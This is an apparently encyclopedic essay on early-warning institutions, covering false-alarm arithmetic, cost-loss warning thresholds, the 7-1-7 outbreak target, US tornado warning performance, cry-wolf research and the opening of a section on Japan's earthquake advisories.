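# Early-warning institutions for biological and technological risks: timeliness, false alarms and credibility

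## What a warning institution does and how its errors are counted

An early-warning institution, or warning institution for short, is a body whose standing task is to tell others that a specific danger is near, so that they can act in time. National weather services are among the oldest examples. They began issuing storm warnings for shipping in the late nineteenth century, when the telegraph first let observations travel faster than the weather. A centre in the Pacific has warned of tsunamis since 1949. Health ministries watch for outbreaks, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, can declare an international emergency. More recently, governments and companies have begun building similar arrangements for biological attacks and advanced artificial intelligence.

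Early-warning institutions nearly always work from incomplete evidence. If they wait for proof, the warning may come too late to use, but if they act on the first hint, they will often raise false alarms, which cost money and may reduce trust. In an opinion article on disaster warnings, Samarajiva and Gunawardene write that nobody can be both timely and totally accurate. Judging whether an institution warns too often or too late therefore depends partly on arithmetic that is less intuitive than it looks.

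### From signal to response

A warning starts with a signal, such as a radar echo or a cluster of unexplained deaths. Someone verifies the signal, an official decides whether the evidence justifies a warning, a message goes out, and the people who receive it respond or don't. Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues (2023), in *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain*, compare the specialists along this chain to mountains joined by bridges of communication, and argue that if one bridge fails, even the best possible forecast is essentially useless.

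Disease surveillance often fails at the first step, detection. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023), a study of a speed target for outbreak control, reviewed 41 health events with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to identify what had slowed them down. The officials named 41 obstacles to detection. Twelve were cases of health workers not suspecting the disease, and only four were slow laboratory confirmation. Of the 32 obstacles to notifying the authorities, seven were failures to report. Among the 56 obstacles to response, the most common was a lack of money or other resources to begin.

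Better instruments would remove only some of these obstacles. Steele, Orefuwa and colleagues (2020), in *Earlier Outbreak Detection*, split detection into local recognition, local reporting, local assessment, reporting to a higher level and assessment there. They asked 52 participants at two workshops, many of them senior health officials, what each step needs. Overall, participants mentioned governance (laws, standard procedures and policy) more often than technical capacity, although technical capacity ranked first for the early local steps in the lower-income group. These counts reflect experienced opinion, which is weaker evidence than measured delays.

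In the floods in the Spanish region of Valencia on 29 October 2024, the forecast was good, but the alert to mobile phones came too late for the worst-hit districts. According to Reuters, the national weather service raised its rain alert to red at 07:36. Valencia University had told its staff the day before to stay away, and several town halls had closed public facilities. The German broadcaster DW reports that the regional authorities advised against driving that morning and, shortly before midday, warned towns along the Magro river. But the worst flooding came down the Poyo ravine, a different and usually dry watercourse. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, when, as *Assessing the Public Service Role of News Reporting* recounts, the worst-hit districts south of the city were already under water. More than 220 people died. A red alert for rain does not identify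 the ravine that will flood, so the officials had to use their judgement, but the university had made a similar judgement a day earlier.

People may ignore a warning even when it arrives promptly. Samarajiva and Gunawardene attribute more than 1,000 deaths in Cyclone Sidr, which struck Bangladesh in November 2007, to communities that ignored the warnings after a false tsunami alert two months earlier. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings because of earlier false alarms. Researchers have tested how strong it is by studying tornado warnings.

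The message link is also harder to manage when people could cause or worsen the danger, because the warning itself might help them. A notice explaining exactly how someone made a virus more transmissible, or how an intruder got past a network's defences, might help an imitator, whereas publishing a hurricane's track cannot strengthen the hurricane. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. An institution can withhold the details or share them with a small group, but outsiders can then check less of the warning and must take more of it on trust.

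### Hits, misses and false alarms

A false alarm is a warning that the warned-of event does not follow. A miss is an event that arrives without a warning, or with one too late to use. A warning that the event does follow, with time to act, is a hit, and silence when nothing happens is a correct negative. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, illustrates the count with an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

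| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The 38 false-alarm days give two different error measures. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms, here 38 of 120, or 32%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless situations that set off an alarm, here 38 of 260, or 15%. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning needs the ratio, while an engineer tuning a detector usually works with the rate.

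The term "false alarm rate" is used inconsistently. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use it for the false alarm ratio, while Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses it for the false-positive rate. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *Corrigendum* (2009) under the heading "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" The count of false alarms is also disputed. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US tornado warnings, argues that the standard metrics misstate the actual number.

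Neither measure includes misses. In the rain example, the forecasters correctly forecast 82 of 105 wet days, a hit rate of 78%. They could have lowered their false alarm ratio by forecasting rain only when they were nearly sure, but they would have missed more wet days.

The table also leaves out time, which needs two measures. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. Detection delay is the time between the start of an event and its recognition. On 11 April 2012 a magnitude 8.6 earthquake struck off Sumatra, and several countries around the Indian Ocean warned their coasts before anyone could be sure that a tsunami was coming. Sri Lanka stopped coastal trains and shut off electricity. No tsunami came, so the table counts these warnings as false alarms, but waiting for certainty would have used up the lead time that makes a warning useful.

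### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The base rate is how often the dangerous event occurs among all the situations watched, and it affects the false alarm ratio more than most people expect. Suppose an institution screens 10,000 signals, of which 10 are real. Its detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. About 92% of the resulting 109 or so alarms are false, even though the detector correctly dismisses 99% of the harmless signals.

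With the same detector and a different base rate, the picture changes completely:

| Real events among 10,000 signals | Real events caught | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |

A high false alarm ratio is therefore weak evidence of incompetence when the danger is rare. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide to competence. In the case with 10 real events, the detector classifies 99.0% of signals correctly, but a machine that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly.

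This is why the chain has a verification step. Suppose the institution puts its 109 alarms through a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. About 8 real events and 1 false alarm survive, and the false alarm ratio drops from 92% to 11%. However, the institution misses roughly one more event, and its warnings are delayed by the time the second test takes. The second test adds little if it is prone to the same errors as the first.

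### When a warning is worth issuing

A warning threshold is the probability, or the amount of evidence, at which an institution issues a warning. Meteorologists have a standard rule for setting it, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, derive in a few lines. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a warning, *L* the loss that acting averts, and *p* the probability of the event. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event comes. Doing nothing costs *L* if it comes and zero if it does not, or *pL* on average. Acting is the cheaper course when *pL* exceeds *C*, that is, when

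*p* > *C*/*L*.

If acting costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. Warnings issued at exactly that probability will be false 19 times in 20, but they are still justified, because twenty responses cost 20 in total and the one that proves necessary saves 20. Warnings issued at a higher probability save more than they cost on average. Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they respond, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss (*C*/*L*) is therefore one tenth, so the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms may then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

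The false alarm ratio over a whole season is usually lower than it would be if every warning were issued exactly at the threshold, because many warnings are issued at probabilities well above it. If forecast probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a 5% threshold would produce a false alarm ratio of just under 48%. For rare dangers, where most forecasts are near the bottom of the scale, the ratio is closer to 95%.

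In the screening example, each of the 109 alarms has about an 8% chance of being real, which is above the 5% threshold. Acting on all of them costs 109 and saves 9 times 20, or 180, so the institution is worth having even though 92% of its alarms are false. If each event threatened a loss of only 10, acting on the alarms would save just 90, and the institution would not be worth having.

This assumes that a false alarm costs only the wasted response. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general rule in which each of the four outcomes has its own cost. That rule can easily include lost trust. If every false alarm costs *T* in lost trust on top of *C*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *T*)/(*L* + *T*). With *C* = 1, *L* = 20 and *T* = 2, it rises from 5% to about 14%.

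Roulston and Smith model the same worry by assuming that a smaller share of people obey warnings when the threshold for issuing them is lower. In the simplest version, where protective action costs very little and forecast probabilities are evenly spread, the best threshold is 58%. That is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service then used for its early warnings of severe weather, and far above what the plain rule would recommend. But when they made dangerous events rare and the public quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5%. The whole adjustment also depends on the link between false alarms and obedience, which they concede is poorly understood.

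On Stephenson's analysis, however, a body that exists to prevent the worst outcomes should accept more false alarms than one that aims to minimise average losses. Stephenson considers a hazard that strikes on average one day in 30, with *C*/*L* at one tenth. Tuning the system to minimise average losses gives a false-positive rate of 8%, while tuning it to limit the losses of an unusually bad month gives 23%. The gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer.

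The right threshold also depends on whose *C* and *L* are used. An airport and a farmer face different costs from the same storm, so no single threshold suits both. Roulston and Smith propose publishing the probability and letting each user decide. Another option is a graded warning, with each level tied to a different response, so that weak evidence can trigger cheap precautions and expensive ones can be left for later.

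### What waiting costs

As shown above, verification removed almost all the false alarms but also screened out about one real event. At the same prices, it raises the net saving from 71 to about 153 if the second test takes no time. If the delay forfeits more than about half of what prompt action would have saved, the institution does better to act on all 109 unverified alarms.

Epidemics can use up that margin quickly. If cases double every five days, then after *t* days there are 2^(*t*/5) times as many. During a week's wait for a laboratory result, cases grow to 2.6 times their starting number. After 15 days they have grown to eight times that number, so an outbreak of 20 cases has become one of 160, each with contacts to trace.

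Officials never see those cases directly. They see reports, which are incomplete and late. Parag and colleagues worked out what this does to an institution that acts when reported cases cross a fixed line. In a growing epidemic the reports cross the line later than the infections did, by

lag = reporting delay + doubling time × log₂(1/share of infections reported).

If infections double every five days, the warning comes five days late when doctors report half of all infections and ten days late when they report a quarter. A week's reporting delay extends the second lag to 17 days, during which infections grow more than tenfold. In a shrinking epidemic, underreporting and delay partly cancel out, because missing reports make the outbreak look smaller than it is and late reports make it look larger.

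The same authors then simulated a government that used an optimising algorithm to time a lockdown. With COVID-19 settings, realistic flaws in the data delayed the start by two to four weeks and the end by less than one. With Ebola settings, they delayed the start by four to five weeks. The authors conclude that growing epidemics may justify acting ahead of the data, even at the risk of more false alarms. Their model assumes that the population mixes evenly, which real populations do not, but the lag formula is simple enough that the direction of the result is hard to doubt. Late reporting of cases seems to be a worse flaw than missing them, since *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* found control strategies less robust to delayed cases.

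Some systems try to warn earlier by monitoring conditions that precede cases. WHO's *Quality criteria for the evaluation of climate-informed early warning systems* describes forecasts that combine surveillance with weather data, on the ground that routine case reports often arrive too late for prevention.

### The 7-1-7 target

Health agencies can now measure these delays against a common target, 7-1-7, which asks a country to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities within 1 day, and complete the first response within 7 more. Resolve to Save Lives, the health organisation that developed the target, started from the speeds countries were already achieving. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, with a median of 8 days to detection and 3 to notification. The developers compared these figures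 with the incubation periods of epidemic diseases. The target's three periods add up to 15 days, so even if a country just meets it, an outbreak that doubles every five days could be eight times its original size when the last early measure is in place.

The definitions matter, and the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) sets them out:

- **Emergence** is the day the first known linked case fell ill, for a disease not normally present. For an endemic disease it is the day cases passed a preset level.
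- **Detection** is the day anyone first recorded the event, in a clinic's log book or a media-scanning system, for instance. A recorded suspicion is enough, without laboratory confirmation.
- **Notification** is the day a public health authority responsible for action first heard of it. This is usually a local office, and reporting to the WHO is a separate and later step.
- **Completion of the early response** is the day the last of seven actions took place: starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, beginning case management and infection control in health facilities, beginning countermeasures in the community, informing the public, and setting up coordination.

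Investigators reconstruct the date of emergence afterwards, and they may move it earlier as they find earlier cases. An outbreak that seemed, in its second week, to have met the target may therefore turn out to have missed it.

Results so far are mixed. The table combines the five-country study with *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Liberia) and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Thailand).

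| | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 (41 events) | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, January 2024–June 2025 (134 events) | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 (1,435 events) | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The table does not support a fair ranking of the five countries, because officials in each chose which events to review, and only 827 of the Thai events had complete enough records for the last column. It is more useful for showing which target each country missed most often. Liberia most often missed the target for early response, and Thailand the target for notification, although the median Thai notification came on the same day as detection. In a single outbreak, the delay can be even more concentrated in one stage. Dates in a presentation by Lamorde (2023) show that Uganda's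 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, was detected 43 days after it emerged, with notification on the same day and the early response 9 days later. Part of the delay comes from patients seeking care late. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), which draws on 1,680 outbreaks, identifies this as the most widespread obstacle.

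The target measures only speed and does not count false alarms. A country could therefore improve its score by reporting every fever, and the score would not reflect the burden of the resulting false alarms.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

The table of hits and false alarms assumes that responding to a warning doesn't change whether the event happens, which suits weather better than disease. A tornado touches down whether or not people take shelter, but an outbreak may stop because health workers heard the warning and isolated the first patients. Resolve to Save Lives' *Epidemics That Didn't Happen* uses its own outbreak data to argue that, with fast detection and response, an outbreak might never occur. Anyone who scores warnings by outcomes then counts such a warning as a false alarm because no epidemic followed.

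Successful responses can make an agency's false-alarm rate look much higher than it is. For example, if an agency issues 20 warnings about outbreaks, 5 of which would become epidemics if left alone, and health workers stop 4 of those 5, the record shows one epidemic and 19 apparent false alarms. The recorded false-alarm rate is 95%, but the true rate is 15 in 20, or 75%. If the health workers had stopped none of the epidemics, the recorded rate would have been the correct 75%, and the agency would have looked more accurate.

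Agencies can also use this argument as an excuse, claiming after any false alarm that their warning prevented harm. Distinguishing a false alarm from a successful warning takes evidence about the danger itself: a laboratory result that shows the pathogen was present, infections that stopped when contacts went into quarantine, or a comparable town that did nothing and had an outbreak. Resolve to Save Lives promotes fast response and picks its cases to illustrate it. Its report gives reason to believe that prevented epidemics exist, but it cannot establish what share of apparent false alarms they make up.

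## Tornado warnings and how false alarms affect the public's response

Tornado warnings are easier to check for accuracy than outbreak alerts because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado occurs. The US National Weather Service has records of its tornado warnings and their outcomes since 1986, and it adds thousands more each year. It issued 3,014 in 2025, according to its director (Graham 2026, *From Vision to Value*). Few other warning systems have so much evidence on how often they are wrong, and researchers have used these records to test whether false alarms make people stop responding.

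### How the service issues and scores a warning

Tornado alerts usually come in two stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). Forecasters at the national Storm Prediction Center issue a tornado watch when conditions favour several tornadoes or a single intense one. A watch typically lasts six to eight hours, and the centre tries to issue it at least two hours before the first tornado. Later, one of 122 local forecast offices issues a tornado warning if someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one. On radar, forecasters look for patterns such as a small region of intense rotation. Many rotating storms never produce a tornado, so warning on radar alone leads to some false alarms, but it gives more lead time than waiting for a sighting.

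A tornado warning gives the area at risk, how long the warning lasts, the hazard and the precautions to take. It reaches people through sirens, television, radio and mobile phones. Until October 2007, local National Weather Service offices warned whole counties, but they now warn a smaller area along the storm's likely track.

After issuing tornado warnings, the National Weather Service compares them with spotters' observations and surveys of storm damage, according to *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, a dataset from its parent agency, NOAA. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) describe the three official measures in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, a review that the Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned. The goal for the false alarm ratio is 71% or less, so the service can meet it even when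 about seven warnings in ten are false. For the detection rate, the service divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments, calculates the share that fell inside a current warning, and averages those shares over all tornadoes. The goal is at least 72%. Lead time is averaged over the same segments, with unwarned ones counted as zero, and the goal is at least 13 minutes.

The official lead time for a tornado warning can mislead because it is an average over the tornado's whole path. On 13 December 2022, a tornado in the area covered by the Dallas–Fort Worth office stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, so people at the start of its path had no notice. The official method counts one segment for each minute from 0 to 16, or 17 in all. The first seven segments score zero, and each of the other ten scores the number of minutes since the warning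 was issued, from 0 to 9. The scores add up to 45 minutes, which divided by 17 gives an official lead time of 2.65 minutes. The same late warning would have had a longer official lead time if the tornado had lasted longer.

The agency's public dashboard nevertheless described the figure as the time between the warning and the tornado. Bewley and colleagues calculate that since 2017 the segment method has raised the reported average by 0.85 minutes, or 12%, over the older method, which looks only at touchdown. The official average would therefore be about 8 minutes and the older-style average about 7, both far below the goal.

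### Three decades of scores

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, avoided these problems by asking of every tornado from 1986 to 2016 whether a warning came before touchdown, during the tornado or never. Some of their yearly figures are:

| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned during the tornado | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
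| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Some of the early improvement came from better science and some from a greater willingness to warn. Brooks and Correia separate the two using signal detection theory, which treats forecasters' ability to tell tornadic storms from harmless ones separately from how much evidence they require before warning. On their analysis, forecasters became better at telling storms apart in the early 1990s, most likely because of new Doppler radars. In the late 1990s they mainly lowered their threshold for warning, and in the early 2000s their skill rose again. Forecasters were warning of more tornadoes, but the notice they gave for those they warned of in advance barely changed, averaging 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

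In 2012, the share of tornadoes that had warnings and the false alarm ratio both fell abruptly, and average notice dropped to 15.6 minutes for 2012–2016. Forecasters' overall skill stayed constant, which suggests that they had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The timing is consistent with this, because the National Weather Service faced calls to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri. Its forecasters also began to make most warnings last about 30 minutes instead of 45.

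The reduction in false alarms came with a large loss of detections. At a false alarm ratio of about 75%, roughly where the service stood before the change, Brooks and Correia's model predicts that lowering the ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two points. The exact size of the drop depends on their assumption that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider produces a tornado. They call that figure arbitrary, but the model predicts a drop whatever figure is used.

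The drop in detection and lead time probably caused fewer deaths than one would expect from those numbers. Detection fell most for weak tornadoes, which are by far the most common. According to Bewley and colleagues, an average year between 2008 and 2022 had about 1,400 tornadoes, of which only 44 rated EF3 or above on the enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5 according to damage. The service has met its lead-time goal for these stronger tornadoes since 2008. The loss of three minutes' notice may also matter little, since earlier work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter associated longer lead times with fewer deaths only up to about 15 minutes. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) of the weather service point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official goals are the same for tornadoes of every strength.

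The balance between false alarms and missed tornadoes has largely stayed where it moved in 2012. The service met its false-alarm goal in nine of the 12 years that Bewley and colleagues reviewed, but it has not met its goals for detection or lead time since fiscal 2011. Performance also varies widely between local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes, and the evaluators could not establish why. In October 2026 the complaints were about missed tornadoes. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026), the meteorologist Alan Gerard reported that colleagues had sent him a series of worrying cases. He also described social media posts about a tornado near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning although its debris was visible on radar. He did not attribute the problems specifically to the budget and staffing cuts of the previous two years.

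### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. The paper used a regression on casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare otherwise similar tornadoes. A rise of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period over which the ratio was measured. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, and Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in order to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

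*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey on how people view warnings, which a regression on deaths cannot show. Respondents said how accurate they thought the warnings were, how much they trusted the weather service, and what they would do in a hypothetical warning. People who thought the system made many errors trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say that they would protect themselves. The researchers also matched the answers to the service's archives and found that the actual record of local warnings explained part of what people believed. Knowledge and demographic characteristics explained some of the rest.

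Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) could not reproduce the full chain from a county's false alarm record to residents' beliefs about it and then to their behaviour. Their paper, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, compared survey answers about responses to tornado warnings with each county's actual false alarm ratio. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, as Simmons and Sutter would predict. But the actual ratio did not predict the ratio people thought their county had, nor did that perceived ratio predict how they responded to warnings.

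Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found even less support for the cry-wolf effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, where tornado warnings are frequent. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people would take protective action. Participants overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates were unrelated to the local record. Those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take protective action. This may be because people who take every warning seriously are more likely to notice false alarms.

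Only an experiment can vary false alarms while keeping everything else the same. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports one in which participants decided, over a long series of forecasts, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost money, and leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants received advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms. When false alarms were more frequent, participants followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

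False alarms may have less effect on people who can check an alarm for themselves. In *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close. The alerts came from five air-traffic facilities with different rates of false alerts. They found little sign that controllers at the facilities with more false alerts ignored the true ones or reacted late. Unlike controllers, who can look at the aircraft on the screen, a family in a basement usually cannot see whether the storm is rotating.

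### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ripberger and colleagues found that perceived accuracy affected what people said they would do, while Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm ratio affected what people said they had done. These results are compatible only if people's perceptions match the actual ratio reasonably well. They partly did in Ripberger and colleagues' survey, but not in the other two.

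It is unclear how a false-alarm ratio that residents cannot estimate could change what they do. They may get used to sirens without keeping count, in which case asking them about percentages would be a poor test. Or counties with high ratios may differ in some other way that the regressions missed and that makes people less likely to shelter or more likely to die. For instance, local offices differ in detection and lead time as well as in false alarms, and may differ in how clearly they write their warnings. I would not rule out either explanation on the present evidence.

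Survey answers and deaths also measure different things. Saying that one would go to the basement takes no effort, so surveys probably overstate how often people take shelter. They may also miss a decline in response that appears only during real warnings, when people have to interrupt what they are doing. Deaths are real outcomes, but few tornadoes kill anyone, and whether they do depends heavily on what they hit.

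Trainor and colleagues found that members of the public define "false alarm" in widely varying ways. If a warning covers 500 square kilometres and the tornado damages 5, the warning officially counts as a hit, but 99% of the warned area has no tornado damage, and many people there may remember a false alarm. A warning for a storm that brings down trees but produces no tornado officially counts as a false alarm, although the people who sheltered may be glad they did. The near misses that *False alarms and close calls* proposed separating from ordinary false alarms fall between these cases. A county's official false-alarm ratio is therefore only a rough guide to what any one household has experienced.

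Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service had no data on how the public responds to its messages, so its own records cannot show whether false alarms affect that response. Officials told them that the service lacked the staff and resources to measure it formally. Twenty years earlier, NOAA had defended missing its false-alarm target for fiscal 2005 by citing surveys in which emergency managers and the media called more false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection. But these groups use warnings professionally, so their views are weak evidence of whether households would tolerate more false alarms.

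The total number of warnings may matter as much as the false alarm ratio. Graham's figures for 2025 include 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings and 5,230 flash flood warnings, many times the number of tornado warnings. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather communication at the University of Illinois, told NPR Illinois for *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026) that people who repeatedly have to assess a risk may become desensitised to it. The state's climatologist admitted in the same report that even he can end up dismissing flood and thunderstorm warnings. These are expert impressions, and Lim and colleagues' finding on the number of tornado warnings points the other way.

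I think the evidence shows that a cry-wolf effect probably exists but is much weaker than in the fable. Even Simmons and Sutter's upper estimate, 29% more deaths for a sizeable rise in the false-alarm ratio, is far from what we would expect if the public had stopped responding to warnings.

### Should forecasters raise the threshold?

If false alarms do reduce obedience, an institution might do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith work out how much less by adding one quantity to the cost–loss rule: *q*, the share of people who obey a warning. Obedient people pay the cost *C* of acting, and the others run the risk *p* of the loss *L*, so the average cost when a warning is in force becomes

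*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*.

In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and *q* equals the warning threshold. A forecaster who warns at 10% then persuades one person in ten, and one who warns only at 90% persuades nine in ten. Writing *c* for *C*/*L*, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

*p*\* = [2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)] / 3.

At the shepherd boy's prices, $60 for a response and $600 for the sheep, *c* is 0.1. The square root is then 1.56, and the best threshold is (0.2 + 1.56)/3, or about 59%, compared with 10% under the plain rule. The same model gives the consequences of each choice:

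| Policy | Villagers who respond | False alarm ratio | Attacks without a warning | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | – | – | 100% | $300 |
| Warn at 10%, full obedience | 100% | 45% | 1% | $57 |
| Warn at 10%, obedience depends on threshold | 10% | 45% | 1% | $276 |
| Warn at 59%, obedience depends on threshold | 59% | 21% | 34% | $199 |

If the boy waits until he is 59% sure, he fails to warn of a third of the attacks, but the village still saves $77 a day because many more people come when he calls. Disobedience raises the cost from $57 to $276, and even the best possible threshold removes only about a third of that increase.

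The example exaggerates what an institution could gain in practice. It assumes evenly spread probabilities, which imply a wolf every other day, and villagers who are extremely sensitive to false alarms. Roulston and Smith therefore also modelled a gentler fall in obedience, setting it equal to the threshold raised to a power λ. When λ is zero, false alarms have no effect. With a *C*/*L* of 1% and high-probability forecasts still common, they found the largest saving, more than half the average cost, when λ was about 0.2. The best threshold was then about 30%. Under their formula, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% would increase obedience from 40% to 79%.

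Tornado forecasters rarely have such confident forecasts to wait for. Raising the threshold mostly reduces detections, as it did in 2012, and the model's savings are small for such rare events. Simmons and Sutter found that the two kinds of error roughly balance, which also gives little reason to move the threshold in either direction. Changing who receives the warning and what information it contains seems more promising.

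### Smaller areas and more informative messages

The 2007 change from county-wide warnings to warnings for storm-shaped areas was a large-scale trial of the first approach. Brooks and Correia found no significant change in detection, false alarms or lead time when it took effect. However, the official false alarm ratio counts warnings, regardless of how many people each one disturbs. Suppose a county has ten warnings a year, seven of them false. If each now covers a random quarter of the county, the false alarm ratio is still 70%, but the average resident is covered by 2.5 warnings a year instead of ten, and by 1.75 false ones instead of seven.

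Smaller warning areas prevent much unnecessary sheltering, even if the share of warnings that are false alarms stays the same. Whether they also preserve trust depends on whether people react to the number of false alarms or to that share, and existing studies do not settle which. A county loses much of the benefit if it sounds all its sirens for a warning that covers only one corner of it.

The evidence for stating probabilities is more direct. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants who received a numerical estimate of the chance of freezing along with the advice followed it more often and made better decisions. The improvement was larger than that from slightly reducing false alarms. A probability gives people a reason for the advice, and someone who hears that the chance is 30% has less cause to feel misled when nothing happens. Roulston and Smith add that stating probabilities spares forecasters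 from having to guess how many false alarms their audience will tolerate.

The result may not carry over to tornadoes. The participants made the same decision many times and soon learned the consequences, whereas a household may face only a few tornado warnings a year and has minutes to respond. Also, if 70% of warnings are false, the average warning means a 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area, but the chance at any one house is far lower. Giving people a precise figure for their house might persuade them to stay upstairs, even though avoiding a rare disaster is worth a few minutes in the basement.

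Forecasters can convey a tornado's severity without putting a number on the risk. According to NPR Illinois, they can issue a basic warning or add a tag for "considerable" or "catastrophic" damage, which lets them keep the most alarming language for the storms that seem most dangerous. Trujillo-Falcón also wants every warning to name a reliable source, give clear start and end times, specify the location as closely as possible, and describe the hazard and its risks. The case for tags is plausible, but without data on the public's response, the weather service cannot tell whether they change what people do.

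Forecasters can also send early, uncertain information to a smaller audience. The National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) has developed Warn-on-Forecast, a system that uses computer models to anticipate dangerous storms before radar detects a tornado. According to NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* (2025), forecasters using it in March 2025 alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong EF3 tornado. A fire chief can use two hours' notice to call in crews and check equipment. If no tornado comes, the false alarm has taken up a few people's evening but has not reached the public.

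## Japan's advisories of a raised risk of a great earthquake

Tornado forecasters can watch a storm rotate, but seismologists have no comparable sign that a great earthquake (magnitude 8 or more) is about to happen. They do know that a large earthquake temporarily makes another more likely, and that the second is occasionally bigger. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) bases two advisory systems on this knowledge, one for the Nankai Trough off southwestern Japan and one for the northern Pacific coast. A typical advisory raises the stated chance of a great earthquake in the coming week from about 0.1% to between 0.4% and 1%. By the usual count, at least 99 in 100 such advisories will be false alarms, and officials say from the start that the advisories are not predictions.

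### From prediction to probability

Japan spent four decades preparing to predict a great earthquake, a more ambitious aim than advising of a raised risk. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi argued that a great earthquake threatened Suruga Bay, southwest of Tokyo, and two years later Japan passed a law that assumed scientists would predict it. Nobuo Fukuwa, an earthquake engineer who helped design the present system, tells the history in the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), a collection of papers on the Nankai Trough advisories. He remembers footage of drills in which police cars rushed seismologists to the Japan Meteorological Agency. In 2004 the government added a milder stage of warning because the zone now included Nagoya, a city of two million, where a full warning would have stranded huge numbers of commuters.

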